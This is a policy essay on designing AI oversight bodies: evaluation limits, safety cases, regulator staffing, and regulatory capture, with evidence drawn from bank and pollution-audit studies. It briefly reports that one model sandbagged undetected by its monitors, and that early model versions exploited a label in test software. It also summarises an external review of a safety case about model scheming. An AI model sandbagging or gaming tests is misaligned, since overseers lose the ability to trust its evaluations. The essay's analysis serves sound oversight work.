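The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from July 2026, concludes that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". One difficulty is that once models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it no longer separates a capable model from a much more capable one. OpenAI has retired two of its older cyber tests for this reason. Anthropic had a similar problem with a test of how well models run influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with a risk threshold, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

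High scores can also come from memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many models may have trained on the benchmarks that testers use, and that most developers don't track or disclose this. Astra scored 100% on one cyber benchmark, but OpenAI thinks the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. Tests can also contain accidental clues. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, some early versions of the model used a label in the test software to work out how many correct answers each question had.

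Models' ability to recognise a test also makes safety claims harder to check. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also argues against using a single overall rate of awareness, because models can think about a test in several ways, which affect their behaviour differently. Reading a model's reasoning only partly solves this problem. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform on purpose, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Six days after publishing the card, the company added a warning that observing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

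Finally, the product can change after the test. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August it rewrote the filter, which it says cut these diversions by about 85%. The change helped people with ordinary health questions, and the company checked that the new filter still generally caught dangerous ones. But an outside test of the original filter no longer applied to the product in use. Kalkar and colleagues would limit every finding to the version and conditions that the evaluator examined, and require a new review when either changes.

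### Giving the overseer an argument to attack

System cards contain hundreds of results but often don't explain how those results support the decision to release. A safety case sets out that reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers in safety-critical industries start a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. A safety case helps an overseer because each step is a claim that somebody can try to disprove.

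*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

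The reviewers disputed both parts. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. Barrett and colleagues cited the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage disproves the assumption as DeepMind stated it, but because it was an accident, it is little evidence of how easily a scheming model could escape notice. Their other example, the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million to a software error in 2012, is weaker because the loss was less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the threshold for severe financial harm.

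The reviewers had to set a figure for "severe harm" because DeepMind had not defined it. DeepMind also had not made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities they tested in real use. An untrained reader could easily miss the difference between these two claims.

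The review took six people about a day a week for three months. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, so some of their criticism may hold it to a standard it wasn't meant to meet. They also warn that a safety case can become a document that companies produce only to satisfy a requirement. As one remedy, they suggest that reviewers work out how the system could cause harm before reading the developer's analysis, so that the developer's framing doesn't limit what they look for.

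### Who chooses the definitions and thresholds

Even with a good safety case, the developer usually decides what "safe" means. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that, under the Code, companies set their own acceptable level of risk in advance. The Astra card shows how much judgement this can involve. For a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, OpenAI chose a threshold of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI was open about the difficulty of setting the threshold, but a reader still can't tell whether a model becomes dangerous at 0.60.

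Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers present some value judgements as technical details. Counting refusals as successes is one example, because it risks overstating a model's abilities to avoid missing one. Another is OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Deciding when to stop testing is also a value judgement, because more testing might reveal a problem that there isn't time to find before launch.

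Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers must make such choices. Developers would record each decision there and their principles for making it. The office could then compare companies and ask those that consistently differed from the others why they did so, but it would not prescribe the answers.

One objection is that developers could treat the taxonomy as a form to fill in. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation in general could turn into checklists without scientific rigour. A fixed list would also miss new kinds of choices, and a company could complete every entry without mentioning the decision that mattered most. Officials might also spend months arguing with developers about what belongs on the list. OpenAI, for example, could reasonably reply that its treatment of refusals is ordinary scientific caution.

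There is also a case for leaving more of these choices to developers. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach, in which companies design their own risk practices because they hold much of the expertise, and the government checks their claims. They point out that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules. The taxonomy fits this view because it leaves the decisions with the companies. The taxonomy looks worth trying, mainly because it would let officials compare companies' choices. But an office that knows why OpenAI chose 0.60 still needs some standards of its own to decide whether 0.60 is acceptable.

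### What technical literacy amounts to

An official can do much of this work without knowing how to build a model. Everyone who handles safety claims, lawyers and managers included, should be able to:

- restate a claim so that it specifies the attacker, the baseline and the version of the system
- distinguish a test of what a model can do from a test of its safeguards
- ask how hard the testers tried and how they counted refusals
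- work out how many failures a clean test record still allows at the real level of use
- tell "we found no effect" from "there is no effect"
- notice where the developer chose a definition or threshold, and ask for the reason
- recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion, and call in a specialist

Specialists need to produce evidence as well as read it. Between them, they should be able to:

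- build test software and draw out a model's full abilities, including by training it further
- design an uplift trial and calculate how many people it needs
- attack safeguards as persistently as a well-funded adversary would
- find contaminated questions, accidental clues and signs that a model has recognised a test
- judge results in the field concerned, such as virology or computer security
- take a safety case apart and build the best argument against it

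Few people can do everything on the second list. Barrett and colleagues had combined experience in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and evaluation, but some of them had never worked on a safety case before. Job titles are therefore a poor guide to whether an oversight body has these abilities. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use, with some test cases mixed into ordinary work so that evaluators don't know which ones they are. An oversight body could plant a known error in a mock system card and count how many of its staff find it.

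## Technical staff, pay and budgets

Governments employ few people who can do this specialist work, and published headcounts often make the number look larger than it is. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the EU's evaluation unit five days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Earlier in 2026, Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the whole AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office's total also includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants, according to the European Commission.

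Reports of expansion should be read with the same care. McNeil's (2026) *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* says about 40 positions, probably the same ones, should open during 2027. They would be shared between the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, which together had 71 staff. In late September the safety unit still had only about 40 people, according to a New York Times article that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

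| Body | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, all staff | More than 140 | Before August 2026 |
| EU safety and compliance units together | 71 | End of July 2026 |
| EU safety unit alone | 36, later about 40 | July and September 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, all staff | About 250 | August 2025 |
| UK institute, technical staff | About 90 | August 2025 |
| UK institute, budget | About $80 million a year | November 2026 |
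| US CAISSI, budget | $10 million a year | November 2026 |

Critics have asked for a much larger European team. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts called in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech summary. The Italian research centre CERNAI describes what is probably the same letter, which urged Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to make full use of their powers over the riskiest general-purpose models. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A report by the think tank Pour Demain also recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had wanted more than 200 even sooner, at a time when he counted only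 about 30 people working on the act.

The British staff figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025). ABC News put CAISI's $10 million budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Divided among 250 people, that is about $320,000 each. At the same rate, CAISI could afford about 31 people. These estimates are rough because the British budget and staff figures are a year apart and the budget covers more than salaries.

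### A bank supervisor that lost its staff

These numbers matter more because, as evidence from American banking suggests, companies behave differently depending on how many officials are watching. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, studied savings and loan associations, lenders that mainly financed homes. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In September 1983 the bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, which had better transport links.

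The move was hasty and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the supervision division's 48 staff resigned. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they divided almost 500 lenders between them. The examiners, who checked the lenders' books and worked for a separate federal office, did not leave in such numbers. Examinations per lender still fell by 28%, and most of the later ones lasted less than a day. Supervision took about two years to recover.

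The regional bank moved for reasons unrelated to any trouble among its lenders, and federally chartered lenders everywhere still had to follow the same rules. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore estimate the effect of losing the supervisors by taking the change in risk among lenders in this district and subtracting the change among lenders elsewhere over the same period.

Lenders in the district increased the share of their assets in riskier property investments by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than lenders elsewhere, on average. By the end of 1985 the gap had passed 7 points. They also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital, the cushion against losses, improved slightly relative to their assets, but only because they used accounting devices more. Excluding those devices, it fell by about one percentage point.

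The falling price of oil, on which several of these states depended, does not seem to explain the increase in risk by itself. Lenders in Arkansas took on more risk than lenders in neighbouring Missouri, which also produced little oil but had a different supervisor. Comparable commercial banks in the district, which were not supervised by the Federal Home Loan Bank, showed no such increase.

Early in 1986 the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Examinations more than tripled from 1985, enforcement actions rose by 76%, and the extra risk-taking stopped, but much of the damage had already been done. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused roughly 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. This is their least certain result, because it combines several estimates with an average cost per failure.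 The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), retains the main findings.

Rules did not keep the lenders' risk down when almost nobody was checking, and this is the lesson that carries over best to AI. Like the lenders, AI developers have commercial reasons to go closer to a limit when they expect no inspection. But the lenders had unusually strong incentives to gamble, because a public fund insured their deposits and Congress had recently allowed them into riskier property lending. Their supervisors knew what a risky loan looked like, whereas AI testers are still working out how to measure danger. The supervisors could also press a lender's board to correct a problem. CAISSI has no such power, so a bigger staff there might change developers' behaviour much less.

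The study also compares a functioning staff with almost none, so it is weak evidence of the benefit of going from 36 people to 160. Kandrac and Schlusche acknowledge that an earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient regulators were. The 1986 rescue also depended on trained staff in eleven other districts, and no government has a similar reserve for AI.

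*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, found that banks receiving more supervisory attention had less risky loans and steadier results, without lower growth or profits. This is some evidence against the argument that oversight should be lighter because closer inspection would slow companies down. But a few weeks' delay probably matters more to a developer racing to release a model than to a large bank.

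### How many people would be enough

The answer depends mostly on how thoroughly a body wants to examine each model. The following estimate is for a body with powers like the EU's, and all its inputs are assumptions.

- Ten developers each make four major releases a year, and each review takes 30 person-weeks. That comes to 10 × 4 × 30 = 1,200 person-weeks.
- Twenty serious incidents a year take 10 person-weeks each, or 200.
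- Documents from 30 companies take 10 person-weeks per company, or 300.
- Five legal cases a year take 40 person-weeks each, or 200.

The total is 1,900 person-weeks. If each employee spends 32 weeks a year on this work, and the rest on leave, training, management and building test software, the body needs about 59 people.

Thirty person-weeks is a modest allowance for a full review, which would have to cover at least biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case spent about 16 person-weeks on one argument about one risk. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating took about 28 person-weeks. The other inputs are harder to check, but thirty companies is close to the number that received the Commission's first questions in August. Incidents are also part of the workload, since the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic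 about theirs in November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Low | Staff needed | High | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-weeks per review | 10 | 34 | 80 | 122 |
| Releases per developer each year | 2 | 41 | 8 | 97 |
| Developers | 5 | 41 | 15 | 78 |
| Incidents a year | 5 | 55 | 60 | 72 |
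| Legal cases a year | 2 | 56 | 15 | 72 |
| Person-weeks of documents per company | 5 | 55 | 20 | 69 |

The estimate multiplies developers, releases and person-weeks per review, so a 10% rise in any of them adds about 6% to the total. Person-weeks per review still affects the total most, because it has the widest plausible range. It is also the only one the body can choose. The body would need 25 people with all three at their low values and 322 with all three at their high values.

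By the same arithmetic, a staff of 36 doing all this work would have about 11 person-weeks for each release, less than the outside reviewers spent on DeepMind's single safety case. If the EU's compliance unit took over the documents and legal cases, the safety unit would have about 24 person-weeks for each release. A staff of 160 would have about 110, enough for four studies the size of METR's. The two EU units have a combined staff of 71, above the central estimate of 59, but the compliance unit also has to handle the rest of the AI Act, and lawyers can't do the work of virologists.

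This makes 160 a reasonable request for a body that wants to examine every major release in depth. Someone who favours lighter oversight could reply that most releases don't need such close examination. Suppose the body gave 80 person-weeks to each of the ten most worrying releases and five to each of the other thirty. It would need about 52 people, fewer than in the central estimate, and would examine those ten far more closely. However, it would have to choose the ten before testing them, and it could choose wrongly.

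Annual averages also hide busy periods. In the central estimate, about 38 people work on reviews. If eight releases arrived in the same four weeks and each review had to finish in that time, the body would need 60 reviewers at once. It would have to borrow people, delay some reviews or cut them short.

### Why the posts are hard to fill

Pay is the best-known obstacle to hiring technical staff. According to Transformer, EU job adverts in 2025 offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. EU pay scales are rigid, so managers can do little to improve an offer.

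Because hiring is slow, the office loses some candidates who would accept the pay. Transformer reported that hiring took several months and that some applicants took other jobs while they waited. The office can hire only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance nationalities. Many qualified Europeans have moved to the United States or would rather live in London or Paris than in Brussels. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the office still hadn't filled the post in September 2025. Politis reported that Alessandro Abate of Oxford had become chief scientific adviser by the end of July 2026.

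The British institute started much faster. In under three months it had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. Its initial funding was £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. It could also recruit from nearly every country for many technical jobs. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025, so some of the competition for staff is between governments.

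Anyone who will handle classified threat information or unreleased models must also wait for security clearance, which can undo the advantage of recruiting abroad.

Testers also need computing power. Bounding a failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes almost 30,000 trials, which is affordable at a dollar a trial. But a trial in which an agent works for hours might cost $50, which would bring the cost of the same test to $1.5 million, or 15% of CAISSI's annual budget. Developers can supply the computing power for free, but this gives them control over a resource the testers can't work without.

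### Remedies and their weaknesses

Exemptions from normal pay rules are the most direct remedy. The British institute pays above ordinary civil service rates, and its founders set it up to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has brought top technical people into government despite paying less than companies, and cite the Civil Service Commission's account of recruiting urgently needed specialists. An interesting job with early access to new models evidently makes up for some of the lost salary, though not for everyone. Exemptions are also expensive. Ten specialists at $500,000 each would use half of CAISSI's allocation. They would also earn several times as much as colleagues doing related work, and managers would have to defend that gap to those colleagues and to legislators.

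Secondments bring people in for a limited time from universities, other agencies or companies. The 250 officials who went to the Dallas district in 1986 were in effect on secondment, and they changed lenders' behaviour although they knew nothing about the individual firms when they arrived. An AI body could use secondees for a busy month or an unfamiliar subject. But their knowledge goes when they leave, and the agency that lent them may want them back during the same emergency. Secondees who come from a developer, or hope to work for one, also raise questions about independence.

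Regulators can also borrow expertise without hiring it. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission's work on advanced models, and Anthropic has offered that agency access to its Mythos model. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent scientists whom the Commission has appointed for two-year terms. They can advise on evaluation methods and on which models pose systemic risks, and the office could never afford to employ them. But they are advisers, not testers, so the office still needs staff who can ask them the right questions and turn their advice into a test or a legal demand.

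The AI Act allows the office to contract out testing. Contractors suit work that comes in bursts, and their pay doesn't have to fit the office's pay scales. However, Lawfare describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the office's own staff. If several governments compete for the same few firms, prices will rise before more testers become available. Many of the firms the office might hire also work for developers, and the office needs enough expertise of its own to judge their reports.

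In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists would avoid that conflict by using federally funded research centres. Besides MIT Lincoln Laboratory, it suggests centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, and they already have contracts with the Department of Defense. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable. The added time is the more serious problem because early access is limited to 30 days. The centres' strength in computer security would also be less useful for a model whose main danger was biological, and they are financially independent of developers but not of the government.

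AI tools could reduce the number of staff needed. A model can read thousands of pages, find where a company's private report conflicts with its public one, and draft follow-up questions. In the staffing estimate, halving the time spent on documents would cut the staff needed by about five. Halving the time for model reviews as well would cut another 19, but much of that work is laboratory judgement and experiment design, which are harder to hand over to AI.

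Buying the software alone won't achieve even the smaller saving. A group of outside advisers on the Commission's civil service concluded in October that efficiency gains from AI would depend on administrative change, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). They recommended pilots in two or three volunteer departments by the end of 2027. An AI regulator faces an extra difficulty because the companies it oversees make many of the best tools. An office that used Anthropic's model to check Anthropic's safety case would be relying on the product under review. Another developer's model would help only where the two models make different mistakes.

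## Independence from the companies being overseen

An overseer that uses a developer's model to check the developer's claims depends on the company it is supposed to challenge. This dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which an oversight body comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture seldom requires a bribe, since officials can follow every rule and believe they are being fair while trusting a company more than the evidence warrants.

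### How capture could happen in frontier AI

Money is the most familiar channel of influence. An evaluator that a developer picks and pays wants to be picked again, so it has a reason to write reports the developer will like. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's market for AI evaluation with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research on companies that had ratings from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. An AI evaluator with only four or five possible customers has a lot of business at stake with each of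 them.

Careers can have a similar effect. An official who hopes to work for a developer may avoid annoying it, and one who used to work there may give old colleagues the benefit of the doubt. In this small field, people have moved both ways between developers and the organisations that evaluate their models. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, as head of AI safety at the institute that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British institute. None of these moves is evidence that anyone favoured a past or future employer.

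Officials can also be captured because they depend on companies for information, even when nobody stands to gain personally. If a company tells them that a two-week delay would be ruinous, or that a proposed test is technically meaningless, they may have no other source to check with. Over time they may adopt the industry's view of what is normal, including its thresholds and its idea of a thorough test.

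A shared outlook is harder to detect than a financial conflict. Evaluators and developers often read the same papers and have the same friends. They may all believe, for example, that the world is safer if a careful company stays ahead of its rivals, which makes any delay to that company look dangerous. Evaluators who expect disaster may have the opposite bias and overstate what they find. Kalkar and colleagues think that disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain.

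An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on the company for future access. Without access it has no findings to publish and little to offer donors or recruits, so it may soften its wording to keep that access. A government institute without statutory power is in the same position.

### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on how payment influences auditors comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to be audited every year by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. The rules already included safeguards that required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and allowed the regulator to strike off firms for false reports.

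Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly $800. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. At these prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half the plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old system. The new rules had four parts:

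- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

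Near the end of the second year, the researchers also arranged surprise back-checks at plants under the old system to compare reported and measured pollution in both groups.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Airborne particle readings reported as just within the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
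| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of particle readings exceeded the limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors mostly reported results slightly below the limit, which made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some clustering below the limit remained.

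About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues had evidence that those readings were genuine.

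The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Honest reports probably affected these plants most because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants just above it. An independent AI evaluator whose findings lead to no penalty may therefore produce better reports without making models any safer.

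### Which part did the work

The trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks, accuracy pay and the higher fee. The researchers introduced the first three together at the same plants, and the sample was too small to test each one alone.

One hint is that reported pollution under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend when accuracy pay began, although this was a comparison over time, not a randomised one. The researchers could largely rule out that more honest firms had volunteered for the new system. Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year and 15 in the second, and these firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new rules.

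In theory, the parts should also work better together. Suppose *V* is the future business an auditor keeps by pleasing a plant, *B* is any bribe the plant offers, *q* is the chance that someone catches a false report, and *L* is what the auditor then loses. Cheating is profitable when *V* + *B* > *qL*. Under the old system, *V* was substantial and *q* was close to zero, so the threat of losing certification hardly deterred cheating. Random assignment removes most of *V* but leaves *B*. Back-checks raise *q*, and better pay raises *L* because the auditor has more income to lose. Higher pay without back-checks would deter little cheating, since *q* would still be close to zero.

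Checking one reading in five deters faking more than the fraction suggests. If the checks are independent, an auditor who fakes ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but their calculation relies on strong assumptions and counts only part of the cost of cutting pollution.

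The regulator approved similar rules in 2012 and introduced them in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a body that funds evaluations of development programmes. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 rules required random assignment. The trial lasted only two years, so it can't show whether back-checkers would eventually collude with auditors.

Copying the scheme for frontier AI would be difficult. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model in depth. Randomly assigning one of four evaluators achieves little if three of them have ties to the developer. A second team in Gujarat could also repeat the auditors' measurements with the same equipment, but two competent AI teams can get different results because one is better at eliciting the model's abilities. Paying evaluators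 for agreement could therefore punish the better team. A biased AI evaluator can also skip the test most likely to reveal a problem instead of inventing a number. A useful back-check would give a second team the same model and safety claim, but not the first team's test plan.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

Public officials can be lenient as well, even when no company chooses them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied state-chartered American banks. A 1994 law had state and federal supervisors take turns examining these banks every 12 or 18 months. The turns followed the calendar regardless of a bank's condition, so a consistent difference between state and federal ratings of the same bank must come from the supervisors.

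Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed this by upgrading more often. The gap was largest for the quality of management, probably the part of the rating that depends most on judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital under federal supervision. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the tougher supervision reduced new lending, at least in the short run, which weakens one common argument for lighter supervision.

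The difference in ratings could mean that the states were too soft or that the federal agencies were too harsh, but later events suggest that the states were often too soft. States with a wider gap had more bank failures, and a bank whose past gap was one standard deviation wider was about 40% more likely to end up in severe distress. These are correlations, and even the best supervision would leave some banks in trouble.

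The local economy was the strongest likely cause of state supervisors' leniency. They were more lenient when unemployment was high, presumably because they worried about jobs and lending. Such concerns can influence supervisors even without any contact with a company. They could affect oversight in California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters, or in any country that is counting on one AI company for economic growth.

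Examiners' lack of skill was probably another cause. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were less lenient. An examiner who doesn't understand a bank's business may miss a problem or lack the confidence to press the bank about it.

The study found no evidence that the prospect of jobs in finance made supervisors lenient. States whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter, perhaps because the private sector hired the ablest people. This is weak evidence about any individual, since it compares whole states and relies on CVs that former examiners posted online. The result may also depend on how the data are analysed, because the 2012 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* had named capture by industry as a partial explanation. AI testers also have far fewer possible employers than bank examiners, who can be strict with one bank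 and later join any of hundreds of others. Offending one company therefore does more harm to an AI tester's job prospects.

The evidence on fees was ambiguous. Banks paid for state supervision in proportion to their assets but did not pay the federal agencies for examinations. States were especially lenient towards large banks. Fees could explain this leniency, but large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily switch to another supervisor.

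### Boeing employees doing the regulator's work

Delegation makes a regulator dependent on a company in a different way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some manufacturers' employees carry out certification tasks on its behalf because the manufacturers have the engineers and the detailed knowledge. The FAA used this arrangement when certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor, contributed to both crashes.

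The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation and a review of about 600,000 pages of records.

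The Department of Transportation's Inspector General found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. According to HSToday, the Inspector General also found that the delegation arrangement did not ensure that Boeing's certification staff were independent enough, and that FAA engineers struggled to balance certifying aircraft with overseeing Boeing. The FAA accepted all 14 of the Inspector General's recommendations.

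The two explanations suggest different remedies. If FAA officials favoured Boeing, the agency needed different incentives or different people. But if they didn't understand what Boeing's engineers knew, honest officials with the same information would have made the same mistake. The Inspector General's findings fit the second explanation better, though both may be true. Neither inquiry could show what would have happened without delegation. Flying had become much safer over the previous two decades, so delegation can't always be disastrous, and an understaffed FAA doing all the work itself might have missed other defects.

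An AI regulator with a few dozen technical staff will be tempted to let a developer's safety team certify test results on its behalf. This might be reasonable for routine tests that officials can repeat. It would be much riskier for a new kind of capability or safeguard, where the regulator itself most needs to understand the evidence. Company employees who certify results would need to be able to report directly to the regulator, and would need protection from managers trying to meet a launch date.

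*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares audits in nine industries and proposes a similar division. Public bodies would be directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance and security audits and simpler black-box tests. The paper describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure which arrangements work best. It places aviation among the industries with the most public involvement, so a large official role doesn't rule out the kind of dependence on the company seen in the 737 MAX case.

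### Who can withhold money from whom

The Gujarat trial supports taking away a company's power to choose its auditor and control the auditor's pay. Governments could do this for AI companies in several ways, each of which gives someone else power over the pay.

| Funding design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can withhold money |
|---|---|---|
| Tax money | The oversight body | Legislators, from the oversight body |
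| Levy on developers | The oversight body | Legislators, by cutting the levy; a developer, by leaving the jurisdiction or breaking the law |
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator | The administrator, from an evaluator; developers only as with a levy |
| Direct payment | The developer | The developer, from the evaluator |

Funding an overseer with tax money gives developers the least direct control over it, although they can still lobby for a smaller budget. But tax funding makes taxpayers pay for risks that private companies create, and it exposes the overseer to political fights over spending.

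A levy makes the industry pay. Kalkar and colleagues point to the fees that American drug companies have paid towards the review of their products since 1992, and to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. The law requires companies to fund the board, and those that don't pay face legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, oversees the board.

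A levy on frontier AI would have very few payers, which gives the largest of them some leverage. Suppose an office needs $40 million a year and one developer pays half of it. If the law fixes each company's rate and that developer leaves the jurisdiction, the office loses $20 million a year. If the law instead fixes the office's budget and divides it among the companies that remain, the office loses nothing, but those companies' bills double and they would probably complain to legislators. A reserve worth a year's spending would give the office and the companies time to adjust.

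Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund that developers would have to pay into. A separate administrator would choose and pay a private evaluator for each job, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would earn their fee by completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The fund would also set aside money for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

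This is close to the Gujarat scheme, except that Kalkar and colleagues would have a committee choose evaluators on merit, using rotation or competition when several qualify, whereas Gujarat used a lottery. Choosing on merit makes sense when a job needs a virologist, but evaluators would then depend on the administrator for work and might learn which findings it preferred. A lottery among the evaluators qualified for each job would reduce that risk.

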